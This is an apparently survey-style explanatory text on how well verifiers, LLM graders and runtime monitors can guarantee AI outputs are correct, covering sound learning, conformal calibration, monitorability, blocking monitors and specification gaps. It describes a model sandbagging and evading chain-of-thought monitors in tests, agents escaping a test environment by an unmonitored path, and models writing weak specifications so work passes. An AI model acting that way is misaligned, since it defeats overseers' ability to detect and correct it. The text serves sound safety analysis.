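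Many problems have too many correct proofs to list. If the learner gets only one of them at random for each problem, it gets no examples of faulty proofs. It can still use the unanimous rule, which passes only reasoning that every remaining candidate accepts. Balcan and colleagues prove that some sets of candidates require a number of examples proportional to |H|, the number of candidates in the set.

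One construction divides all possible lines of reasoning for a single problem into 1,000 groups. One group is faulty, and each candidate verifier rejects a different group. A correct example shows that its group is sound, which eliminates only the candidate that rejects that group. After 250 examples, at least 750 groups could still be the faulty one. A verifier that accepts half of the correct reasoning must accept some reasoning from about 250 of those groups, and the faulty group is among them with probability at least one third.

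Sound learning needs far fewer examples when the candidates share a simple structure. Suppose there are 20 possible axioms, the valid ones form an unknown subset, and a proof is correct if it uses only valid axioms. There are more than a million candidate subsets, but the learner only has to record which axioms have appeared in correct proofs and pass any new proof that uses no others. Balcan and colleagues show that the number of examples needed grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of subsets. The verifier can pass proofs nobody has seen before if they use only axioms it has recorded.

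### The cost of ruling out every false pass

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that reasoning comes from a fixed source. The verifier judges one line of reasoning after another, in an order that an adversary may choose, and learns the correct verdict after each. The paper counts the verifier's mistakes over the whole sequence. A *soundness mistake* is accepting a faulty step, and a *completeness mistake* is rejecting a correct one.

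If both are allowed, the verifier can take a majority vote among the candidates that have been right so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, and the verifier discards them. Starting from 1,000 candidates, it can make at most nine mistakes, because a tenth halving would leave less than one candidate and the perfect candidate always survives. With |H| candidates, it makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes.

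A verifier that must never make a soundness mistake can accept a step only if all the remaining candidates accept it. When it wrongly rejects a step, it may be able to discard just one candidate. With 1,000 candidates, it can wrongly reject up to 999 steps, or |H| − 1 in general. Balcan and colleagues show that this limit is reached when exactly one line of reasoning is faulty and each candidate rejects only one line, a different one in each case. An adversary presents the correct lines one by one, and the verifier must reject each of them because one remaining candidate rejects it.

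Allowing a single soundness mistake transforms this example. The verifier accepts everything until it accepts the faulty line, learns which line that was, and makes no further mistakes. The improvement is smaller for some other sets of candidates, but Balcan and colleagues give a bound that covers every finite set. For 1,000 candidates, it works out as follows:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
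|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |

These bounds assume that somebody reveals the correct verdict each time. A developer can arrange this during training, but after release a false pass may go unnoticed, and the verifier learns nothing from it. The unanimous rule avoids false passes without later corrections, but it needs them to raise its coverage.

A learned verifier can also guide the system that produces the reasoning. Suppose that system proposes a correct next step half the time, and a problem needs 20 steps. It gets every step right about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the system gets up to ten tries at each one, it completes a correct solution about 98 per cent of the time. Balcan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for learned verifiers. The combined system outputs either a line of reasoning or "I don't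 know", and its reasoning is never faulty if the verifier makes no soundness mistakes.

In this arrangement, a completeness mistake can lead to a soundness mistake. Suppose a developer trains the verifier on records of the system working with a perfect verifier. The learned verifier will sometimes reject a correct step, which the perfect one never does, and the system may then respond in a way that isn't in the records. Balcan and colleagues construct a system that often responds to a wrongful rejection by proposing one particular faulty step, which a verifier trained on the records cannot recognise. They prove that training the verifier on its own exchanges with the system, with correct labels, makes soundness errors much rarer in this case.

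### Setting a threshold by calibration

*Conformal methods* make no assumption about which rule separates true outputs from false ones, but they don't guarantee zero error. In one simple version, a developer scores 99 false outputs, and the verifier passes a new output only if it scores above the fifth-highest of them.

Suppose the new output is false and comes from the same source as the 99. If there are no ties, it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100 among all the false outputs. It passes only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false pass is 5 per cent. With n false examples and the line at the k-th highest score, this probability is k/(n + 1).

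This argument holds even if the score is unrelated to truth. But true outputs then also pass only 5 per cent of the time, so a pass gives the user no information. A bad score therefore makes the conformal verifier useless, though its guarantee still holds. The unanimous rule, by contrast, can pass false outputs if an assumption about the score is wrong.

With a stricter limit on the share of false outputs that pass, fewer true outputs pass too. Suppose the scores of false outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each true output's score is the higher of two random draws from that range. If the developer allows 20 per cent of false outputs to pass, 36 per cent of true ones pass. At a limit of 5 per cent, about 10 per cent of true outputs pass, and at 1 per cent, about 2 per cent do. A limit of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 false examples before the verifier can pass anything, and this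 method can guarantee a limit of zero only if the verifier passes nothing.

The 5 per cent is an average over possible sets of calibration examples as well as over new outputs. A developer may draw 99 examples with unusually low scores and set the line too low. For 9 to 10 per cent of possible sets, the actual false-pass rate is above 8 per cent. The developer can't tell from the scores alone whether her set is one of them.

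The 5 per cent is also an average over all false outputs, so it may not hold for a particular one. Suppose nine in ten false outputs contain an obvious error that the verifier always catches, and the rest contain a subtle error that it misses half the time. The overall false-pass rate is the guaranteed 5 per cent, but an output with a subtle error has a 50 per cent chance of passing.

### Error rates of language-model graders

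Few graders of proofs written in English have any of these guarantees. Developers usually ask a language model to judge each proof, and they compare a sample of its verdicts with those of experts.

*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) tested whether language models could prove lemmas from recent mathematics preprints. In a September 2025 round, each model judged its own proofs. Mathematicians then reviewed 44 of the proofs, 10 to 20 per model.

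| Prover and judge | Share of proofs the judge passed | Share of reviewed passes that experts confirmed | Implied false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.3% | 83% | At least 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.9% | 80% | At least 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 67% | At least 2.4% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. About 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's proofs were false but passed, and about 10.2 per cent were correct and passed. If the judge rejected no correct proofs, the other 89.8 per cent, including the false proofs that passed, were all false. The false-pass rate is then 2.1/89.8, or 2.3 per cent. If the judge rejected some correct proofs, there were fewer false ones and the rate was higher. These are rough estimates because so few proofs were reviewed.

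By this measure, the judges may have rejected more than 97 per cent of false proofs. But because so few of the proofs were correct, between one in six and one in three of those they passed were wrong. Peyronnet and colleagues report that the best accuracy later rose to 40.8 per cent. At that accuracy, only about 4 per cent of passes would be wrong if the false-pass rate had stayed at 2.5 per cent. But the rate may have changed, because stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

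Some reports give only average grades, which can be consistent with almost any false-pass rate. On a set of graduate-level problems in graph theory, *GTBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 82 per cent according to a language-model judge and 81 per cent according to human experts. If there were 100 proofs, these averages would fit a judge that passed all 81 correct proofs and one of the 19 false ones, a false-pass rate of about 5 per cent. They would also fit a judge that passed all 19 false proofs and rejected 18 correct ones, a false-pass rate of 100 per cent. On one topic, the judge and the experts disagreed about the main type of error, and *GTBench* suggests that the judge has trouble with subtle errors of definition in long proofs.

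A judge may also find an error and fail to act on it. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares human and language-model grading of university-level proofs, describes models that identified a fatal error and still gave generous partial credit. One proof needed a graph to be connected but did not state that assumption. The human expert gave it half marks, while the language models did not penalise the omission enough. A developer who turns such grades into verdicts could reject any proof in which the judge reports a fatal error, whatever the grade, but this would not catch errors the judge overlooks.

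The experts' verdicts are uncertain too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 United States olympiad, which produced 48 solutions worth between 0 and 7 points. Two human experts gave the same grade 58 per cent of the time and were within one point of each other 85 per cent of the time. They still agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 language models tested agreed with the expert grades.

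Experts may disagree less when they only have to decide whether a proof is right or wrong. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90 per cent agreement for competitions that grade this way, which still leaves about one proof in ten in dispute. Unless the experts can settle such cases, comparing an AI grader with their verdicts can't establish a false-pass rate of one in a thousand, because the labels would contain more errors than the grader makes.

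### What a clean record supports

Suppose a grader receives n false outputs, chosen independently from some source, and passes none of them. If its false-pass rate on that source is e, the probability of such a record is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

The probability that a grader with false-pass rate e rejects all n false outputs in a test falls to 5 per cent when e is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. A higher rate would make that result less likely, so 3/n is an upper limit on e at the 95 per cent confidence level. A grader that rejects 300 false outputs out of 300 may still have a false-pass rate of 1 per cent. To reduce the limit to one in a million, the grader must reject about three million false outputs without passing any.

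The same step appears in the first formula of Balcan and colleagues, which also covers the case where a developer tests many graders. At least one of 20 poor graders is more likely to have a clean record by chance than a single poor grader is. If the developer tests 20 graders and picks one with a clean record, the limit is (ln 20 + ln 20)/n, or about 6/n. Adjusting a grader until it passes the test creates a similar problem, and the simplest remedy is to use fresh test cases.

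Only false outputs count towards n. If a test set contains 1,000 outputs and 970 of them are true, n is 30, and a grader that passes none of the false outputs has an upper limit of about 10 per cent on its rate of false passes. A developer can instead check the outputs that passed and find that all of them were true. This puts an upper limit on the share of false outputs among passes, which depends on the mixture of true and false outputs as well as on the grader.

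Before asking for proofs, Peyronnet and colleagues needed to know whether each lemma was *self-contained*, meaning that a reader could understand it without the rest of the paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the lemmas with their definitions and judged 254 of them self-contained. GPT-5 then checked these and passed 183, and human reviewers confirmed all 183.

If the lemmas were independent, at most about 1.6 per cent of GPT-5's passes would be false, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The limit on its false-pass rate, the share of non-self-contained lemmas that it passes, is looser. Peyronnet and colleagues write that 17 of the 71 lemmas it rejected were self-contained. That leaves 54 that were not, which gives a limit of about 5 per cent. The caption to their table could also mean that only 17 of the 71 were *not* self-contained, in which case the limit would be about 16 per cent and GPT-5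 would have rejected 54 good lemmas. Lemmas from the same paper share definitions and notation, so they are not fully independent, and the true limits are somewhat higher.

GPT-5 also judged lemmas that it had extracted itself from the same papers. Human reviewers found that 10 per cent of its passes on these lemmas were false, about six times the limit one would infer from its clean record on Gemini's lemmas.

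## Monitors that watch a system as it runs

A verifier can check a proof or a program after it is finished, but a monitor has only the run so far, and the system it watches may do anything next. The monitor's verdict carries a modal guarantee only if it is right however the run continues.

Suppose a user gives an AI agent a file to edit. The agent works in its own folder and stays running afterwards to look after the file. A monitor receives a record of each action as the agent takes it. The user has three requirements:

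- The agent never writes outside its folder.
- The agent eventually returns the edited file.
- The agent keeps making backups forever.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give a rule for choosing between the three verdicts. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the run meets the requirement, false if no continuation does, and "?" otherwise. On a run of four actions, the rule gives these verdicts:

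| Latest action | Never writes outside | Eventually returns the file | Backups forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the file | ? | ? | ? |
| Makes a backup | ? | ? | ? |
| Returns the edited file | ? | true | ? |
| Writes outside its folder | false | true | ? |

Once the agent writes outside the folder, a monitor can tell that the first requirement has been broken, because nothing the agent does later can undo the write. The monitor can never confirm that this requirement has been met, since the agent's next action could always be a write outside the folder. For the second requirement, the monitor can confirm success when the agent returns the file, but it can't confirm failure however long the agent delays, because the agent might still return the file later.

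The monitor can never settle the third requirement. Whatever the agent has done so far, it might make a backup every hour from then on or never make another, so the verdict stays "?" even after a million backups or a year without one.

Bollig proves that a verdict of true or false is permanent. Every continuation of a longer run is also a continuation of the shorter run it extends, so if all continuations met the requirement before, they all still do.

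These verdicts assume that the monitor has no information about how the agent works. If the agent were instead a deterministic program with no outside input, and the monitor could read its whole memory, more could be confirmed. An agent that returned to an earlier memory state would repeat the same cycle forever, so a backup within the cycle would confirm the third requirement. Bauer and colleagues explain that monitors can rarely use this argument because they usually receive the values of only a few variables, and the same values can recur while the rest of the system has changed.

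The difficulty also disappears if the run ends and the monitor can detect this, because the monitor then has a finished run to examine, as a verifier does. An agent that shuts down without having written outside its folder has met the first requirement and failed the third.

### Safety properties and deadlines

The first requirement is a *safety property*, which means that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, credit the idea to a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport and give a formal definition. Let σ be an infinite run and σᵢ its first i steps. A requirement is a safety property if, for every σ that violates it, there is some i such that

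σᵢ followed by β violates the requirement, for every continuation β.

Every violation therefore becomes irreparable at some step, and a monitor that receives every action can report it at that step. "Safety" has only this technical meaning here. "The agent never uses the letter q in a file name" is a safety property, while "the agent eventually shuts down when told to" is not.

The second requirement is a *co-safety property*, because every run that meets it reaches a step after which nothing can violate it. The third is neither a safety property nor a co-safety property. Alpern and Schneider classify the second and third as *liveness* properties, which a run can still meet whatever has happened so far. A monitor can therefore never confirm that a run has violated a liveness property, though it can sometimes confirm that a run has met one.

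They also prove that every requirement is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a user might want the agent to return the file and never write outside its folder. A monitor can report a write outside the folder, but it can't report that the agent will never return the file. It can also never confirm that the agent has met the whole requirement, because the agent may still write outside the folder later.

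A deadline makes failure detectable. If the agent must return the file within 50 actions, the monitor can report true when the file arrives in time and false if the fiftieth action passes without it. But the deadline also changes the requirement, since an agent that returns the file at its fifty-first action misses the deadline but still meets the original requirement. Similarly, "at least one backup in every 100 actions" is a safety property. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) studies requirements with time limits, as well as limits on how many events may pass before a monitor must reach a verdict.

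### A monitor that always answers "?"

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) calls a monitor sound if its verdicts of true and false are always right. This is stronger than soundness for verifiers, which concerns only passes. Even so, a monitor that always gives "?" is sound for every requirement, just as a verifier that passes nothing is sound.

Requiring completeness as well is too demanding. Suppose a run may end at any moment, even before the first action. A complete monitor must then give a verdict as soon as it starts, while the run is still empty. Because verdicts are permanent, the same verdict applies to every longer run. Such a monitor can therefore exist only for a requirement that every run meets or that no run meets.

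*Monitorability* is a condition between these extremes. In 2006, Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks defined a requirement as monitorable after a partial run if some continuation of that run leads to a verdict of true or false. Aceto and colleagues point out that later writers extended this definition to requirements as a whole in two ways. The condition must hold for at least one partial run on the weak reading, and for all of them on the strong reading.

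The requirement "Either the agent returns the file before any error occurs, or it keeps making backups forever" is monitorable on the weak reading but not on the strong one. If the agent returns the file first, the verdict is true. If an error comes first, the run can satisfy the requirement only if the agent keeps making backups forever, so the monitor will give "?" from then on. An operator could switch the monitor off after the error without missing a verdict.

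The first two requirements on the file-handling agent are monitorable on both readings, and the third is monitorable on neither. Bauer and colleagues argue that monitoring suits more than just safety properties, contrary to popular belief. "Returns the file and never writes outside" is neither a safety nor a co-safety property, but it is monitorable even on the strong reading, because a write outside at any point would produce a verdict of false.

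Monitorability means only that a verdict remains possible. If the agent never writes outside its folder, the monitor for the first requirement gives "?" for as long as the agent runs. It never gives a verdict of true, so the guarantee that it has no false passes gives the user no information. Users rely instead on what Aceto and colleagues call *violation-completeness*, which means that the monitor gives a verdict of false on every run that violates the requirement. For a safety property, if that verdict comes as soon as the violation does, "?" means that no violation has happened yet, but the user still doesn't know whether the next action will be one.

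Some monitors replace "?" with provisional verdicts such as "currently true". They can then give an answer for any requirement, but the system's next action may reverse that answer. A user who treats "currently true" as a pass has no guarantee about the rest of the run.

Violation-completeness also depends on what the monitor can observe. Bollig compares systems in which the error itself is invisible. In one, a visible sign always appears two steps after the error, so a monitor can report the error after a short delay. In another, the sign always appears eventually, but there is no limit on how long it may take. In a third, runs with an error look the same as runs without one, so no monitor can tell them apart.

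### Monitors that block actions

An alarm raised after the agent writes outside the folder may come too late to prevent the damage. A *blocking monitor* checks each action before it takes effect and stops the agent if the action would break the rules. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a blocking monitor that prevents a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first state, where it allows every action, and moves to the second when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it.

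Schneider proves that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Halting an agent can stop it from writing outside its folder, but can't make it return the file. In another of his examples, a customer pays for a service, and a monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything except delivering it, but the provider can still do nothing.

A monitor that judges each run by itself also can't enforce some rules about secrecy. Suppose the agent's messages must reveal nothing about the file, and the agent sends the message "done". The message reveals nothing if the agent would have sent it whatever the file contained, but it reveals that there is a password if the agent sends it only when the file contains one. The observed run can be the same in both cases, so the monitor can't distinguish them. It can enforce a stricter rule that forbids sending anything after reading the file,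 but this also blocks harmless messages. The strictest monitor halts the agent before its first action, which prevents every forbidden action but also all useful work.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property by blocking actions. "At least one backup every 24 hours" is a safety property, and a monitor with a clock can report a violation. But the monitor can't prevent the violation by halting the agent, because time keeps passing and a halted agent makes no backups. If the limit is 100 actions instead of 24 hours, the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent just before its hundredth action without a backup. Basin et al. (2012) therefore describe Schneider's conditions for enforcement as necessary but not sufficient.

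The guarantee of a blocking monitor covers only the actions that pass through it. Let F be the set of possible actions that write outside the folder, and M the set of actions that pass through the monitor. A correct monitor blocks everything that is in both sets. To conclude that the agent can't write outside its folder, the user also needs

F ⊆ M,

which means that every way of writing outside passes through the monitor. A monitor that checks the agent's "save file" command might miss a script that the agent starts, or a link inside the folder that leads to a file elsewhere. Schneider makes the same point about the rule against sending messages. There may be many ways to send one, some of them hidden deep in the system, and the rule's author must identify them all. A second monitor on the same command adds nothing if the agent can write by another route.

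According to Kang and Kim, if engineers can list every path out of a system, they can check each one, and the remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the system in use. If they can't list the paths, they need a proof that every path passes through the monitor. Kang and Kim say that in July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment by a path that its monitor did not cover and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

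The agent must also be unable to modify the monitor. If it can edit the monitor's program or record of the current state, it can change "file read" back to "no file read yet" and then send messages the monitor would have blocked. Schneider therefore requires the system to isolate the monitor from the program it watches.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A folder monitor works because a program can recognise a write outside the folder. Nobody has written a comparable test for whether an agent is trying to cheat or sabotage its task. Developers therefore use learned monitors that read the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many language models write before they answer or act. If the text shows a plan to cheat, the monitor flags the run.

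The evidence for such a monitor is its detection rate. If a developer collects 200 runs in which she knows the model cheated, and the monitor flags 180 of them, its detection rate on those runs is 90 per cent. Even if it flagged all 200, its miss rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, by the 3/n limit that applies to graders. She also needs to measure the false alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged every run would have a detection rate of 100 per cent.

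A reasoning monitor has no modal guarantee, for two reasons. It may misread the text, as any learned grader may, and the text may not mention the cheating. In the second case, even a perfect reader would face the same problem as Bollig's monitor for invisible errors, because runs with and without cheating could contain the same reasoning. The folder monitor avoids this problem because it checks the agent's action instead of its reasoning.

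Developers knew about this weakness before the newest models appeared. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, helped write a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. This is a property that models have to varying degrees, whereas Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability as a yes-or-no condition on requirements. The model's documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" across most output lengths.

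OpenAI found that Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. It also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often Astra would escape detection in ordinary use. They do refute any claim that these monitors cannot miss sabotage, since one missed case is enough. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

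The fall in monitorability also shows that a detection rate depends on both the monitor and the model it watches. A developer who measured a monitor's rate on Sol can't assume the same rate for Astra, even if the monitor hasn't changed. The folder monitor's guarantee still holds for a new model, as long as the model's actions still pass through the monitor and the model can't tamper with it.

Comparisons between models have a related problem, because a monitor may catch a larger share of one model's misbehaviour than of another's. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor flagged 80 of them, 40 flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved in 50 tasks and the monitor still caught 80 per cent, or that it misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught only 40 per cent.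 OpenAI reads the result as a sign of better alignment. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was also less likely to violate security and safety restrictions, which supports that reading to the extent that those evaluations don't rely on the same monitors.

OpenAI runs misbehaviour monitoring whenever outside users' requests lead Astra to use tools, but treats it as an additional layer of protection and relies mainly on the model's alignment. Such monitors may have less reasoning to read in future models. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses *looped Transformers*, which repeat some of the model's internal processing before it produces text. The safety researchers who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

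## The gap between the statement checked and the claim meant

A monitor that blocks every write outside an AI agent's folder can still let the agent ruin the user's file inside it. The monitor has enforced its rule correctly, but the rule only restricts where the agent writes, and the user wanted the file undamaged. Any sound verifier can fail its users in this way, because its guarantee concerns the specification and they may care about a different claim.

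Let Q be the set of outputs that meet the specification. P is again the set that the verifier passes, and T is the set of outputs that are true as the user understands them. A user who relies on a pass needs both parts of

P ⊆ Q ⊆ T.

An argument about the verifier can establish that P ⊆ Q. Whether Q ⊆ T depends on how well somebody wrote the specification.

### Answers that are correct but incomplete

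*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a language model that had to find every value of *a* that met a condition. The correct answer was {0, 2}, but the model gave only 2. The checker substituted 2 into the condition, found that it held, and passed the answer.

The equation a² = 2a has the same two solutions and shows what went wrong. Substituting 2 gives 4 = 4, which proves that 2 is a solution. But a user who asked for every solution will also take the answer to mean there are no others, which is false because a = 0 gives 0 = 0. The checker can't find the missing solution because it tests only the values the model proposes.

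Testing extra values helps only if one of them exposes the error. Yin found three false passes in 20 problems checked by sampling values. In each case, the sample missed the value or gap that would have exposed the error.

A stronger specification solves the problem. The equation factors as a(a − 2) = 0, so its solutions are exactly 0 and 2. A verifier that computes this set and compares it with the model's answer will reject "2". Yin recommends this approach and calls the result "completeness", meaning that the answer omits nothing, which is different from the completeness of a verifier. The approach needs a procedure that finds every solution, such as those that exist for polynomial equations up to the fourth degree.

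### Program specifications that admit wrong results

Language models increasingly write both the specifications for programs and the proofs that the programs meet them. A model can then get a program accepted by writing a specification that is too easy to meet.

Wang and colleagues studied a program that returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. A model wrote a specification for it that required the result to have the minimum length, but not to come from the collection. The program was correct, but the verifier would also accept one that returned [9] for a collection containing only [1, 2] and [3].

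Wang and colleagues collected 13,716 files in which a model had written the specification and proof for a Rust program, covering 762 tasks. The program verifier Verus accepted 7,134 of them, and 7,081 of those were suitable for further checks:

- They asked Verus to prove that the specification was trivial, either because no input met its precondition or because every output met its postcondition.
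- They tested the specification on correct results, wrong results and invalid inputs, using 11,641 cases in all.
- They asked Verus to prove that the specification was equivalent to a reference specification for the same task.

Only 42.3 per cent of the accepted files passed all three checks. The rest would not necessarily let wrong programs through, because Verus may have failed to find a proof of equivalence, and some specifications were stricter than the reference, which can't cause a false pass. For 69.4 per cent of the accepted files, Verus proved that the new specification was at least as strong as the reference. For about 24 per cent of the accepted files, a counterexample or a proof of triviality supported the objection.

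The test cases alone rejected 23.6 per cent of the accepted files. Of the files that passed, Verus proved only 63.2 per cent equivalent to their references, so passing was weak evidence. When Wang and colleagues deliberately weakened 415 postconditions, the test cases caught 334 of the changes.

A high acceptance rate didn't reliably indicate good specifications. Within one workflow, the share of tasks on which Verus accepted the model's files was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner than for Llama 4 Maverick, but there was no clear difference in how well the two models' specifications matched the references.

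Some of the references were faulty too. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 as suspicious, and reviewers found likely defects in 36 of them. One reference, for a program that finds the smallest element of an array, did not require the result to be in the array, so −5 would count as the smallest element of [3, 1, 4]. All 11 accepted files for this task included the missing requirement. After Wang and colleagues added it, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to the corrected reference.

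In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. The user and an AI system write this simple program together, then the AI writes a faster one and proves that it always gives the same result. For example, a simple program for finding the smallest element of an array could compare the elements one by one, so it would never return −5 if −5 is not in the array. Someone must still judge whether the simple program does what the user wants.

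### Theorems that change in translation

Suppose a user asks an AI system to prove that every prime number is odd, which is false because 2 is prime. The system translates the claim into Lean as "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" and proves it, and Lean accepts the proof. A user who reads only the original claim and the verdict will wrongly believe that Lean has confirmed the original claim.

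The change may also be in a definition. The system could keep "every prime number is odd" word for word but define "prime" to exclude even numbers, so someone who checks the translation must read the definitions as well as the theorem. For this reason, *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, includes definitions in the 200 translations it uses to test measures of faithfulness.

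*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models translate statements faithfully. Several systems were asked to write each of 227 statements from four university textbooks in Lean, without a proof. A translation *compiles* if Lean confirms that it is a well-formed statement. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared each compiled translation with the original, and a translation was accepted if both rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. For the last two systems in the table, GPT-5.2 was the only judge. All percentages are shares of the 227 statements.

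| System | Compiled | Accepted | Errors found among compiled translations that were not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, drafting and Lean feedback | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

People reviewed the rejected translations from GPT-5.2 with tools. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those from the other systems, so Opus partly judged its own work. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues compared this automated review with human labels and found that it missed about one error in six.

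Part of the problem came from letting the model see Lean's error messages. With no other tools, this feedback raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number accepted from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled without being accepted also rose, from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing a statement until Lean stops reporting errors may end up with one that compiles but means something different from the original.

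One translation concerned a nonempty set of square matrices that contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. In the textbook's version, such a set contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, assigns every matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix when the matrix is not invertible. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions of the Lean version but does not contain the identity.

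This mistake would not lead to a false pass, because the Lean version is false and a sound checker can't accept a proof of it. False passes come from mistranslations that somebody can prove, such as the one about primes greater than 2. *Beyond Compilation* also found some of these, including statements that are always true and statements whose assumptions contradict each other. The error rates in the table measure unfaithful translations, only some of which would lead to false passes.

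### Checking that a translation is faithful

The two judges in *Beyond Compilation* rarely accepted a bad translation. Human reviewers confirmed 67 of the 70 accepted translations by GPT-5.2 with tools, and 44 of 46 by another system, Aristotle. For GPT-5.2 with tools, these figures imply that about 30 per cent of compiled translations were unfaithful before screening, compared with about 4 per cent of those the judges accepted. This is a statistical reduction in errors and doesn't guarantee that any particular accepted translation is faithful.

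The judges also rejected some faithful translations, and this error matters more as models improve. Suppose a judge rejects 10 per cent of faithful translations and accepts 10 per cent of unfaithful ones. If 30 per cent of translations are unfaithful, 79 per cent of its rejections are correct, but that share falls to 8 per cent if only 1 per cent of translations are unfaithful. This may explain why the review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 translations by Astra and Opus that GPT-5.2 rejected. Nobody reviewed the translations by these models that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the models' overall error rates are unknown. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training, since they are public.

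Human reviewers don't always agree on what counts as faithful. Three of them gave the matrix translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Missing context can also cause disagreement, since some books count 0 as a natural number and others don't. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao et al., 2026) therefore divides the comparison into phrases and states the context in which each should be read. Its benchmark has 460 items with 4,982 links between informal and formal phrases. Comparing phrase by phrase lets a reviewer identify the phrase that changed, which a single score for the whole statement does not show.

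If a trusted formal version already exists, Lean can compare the new translation with it by proving that each implies the other. The proofs need a restriction, because any two theorems imply each other in ordinary logic. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" imply each other because both are true, even though they mean different things. *Beyond Compilation* used BEq, a method that checks whether each proof uses the statement it starts from. It certified 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations as equivalent and left the other 70 unresolved. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) warns that comparison with a fixed reference can reject correct translations that are formulated differently, so it tests each translation against a set of auxiliary theorems instead.

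Translation causes the same problem when developers verify the plans of AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when models translate plans and rules into formal language, the syntax is usually correct but the meaning is often wrong. According to the survey, verification based on these translations may give false assurance.

### A verified program inside a larger system

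Sometimes the specification is faithful but covers only part of the system that people use. De Moura describes an experiment at the organisation that develops Lean, in which Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean with little human guidance. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Claude also proved that for every compression level and any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes,

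decompress(compress(data)) = data.

A later version of the theorem, in slides from Lean (2026), replaces the fixed size with a limit that the program's user can set.

The equation guarantees that compressing an input within the size limit never loses data. It does not guarantee that the compressed data is smaller, because a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. It also does not cover decompressing files that other programs produced.

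In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent *fuzz* lean-zip, which means running it on huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not see that the code was verified and give up early. Sixteen fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours.

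Fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified Lean code. This is consistent with the proof but doesn't test it directly, because the tools detect crashes and memory errors, not wrong results. The agent also credited Lean's type system with ruling out whole classes of these errors, so some of the result may come from the language rather than the theorem.

The fuzzing did reveal two faults in code the proof didn't cover. One was in lean-zip's archive parser, which finds the compressed data inside ZIP files. Nobody had stated or proved any theorem about this parser. Each ZIP file records the size of its compressed data, and the parser used this number without checking it. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the real size of the file.

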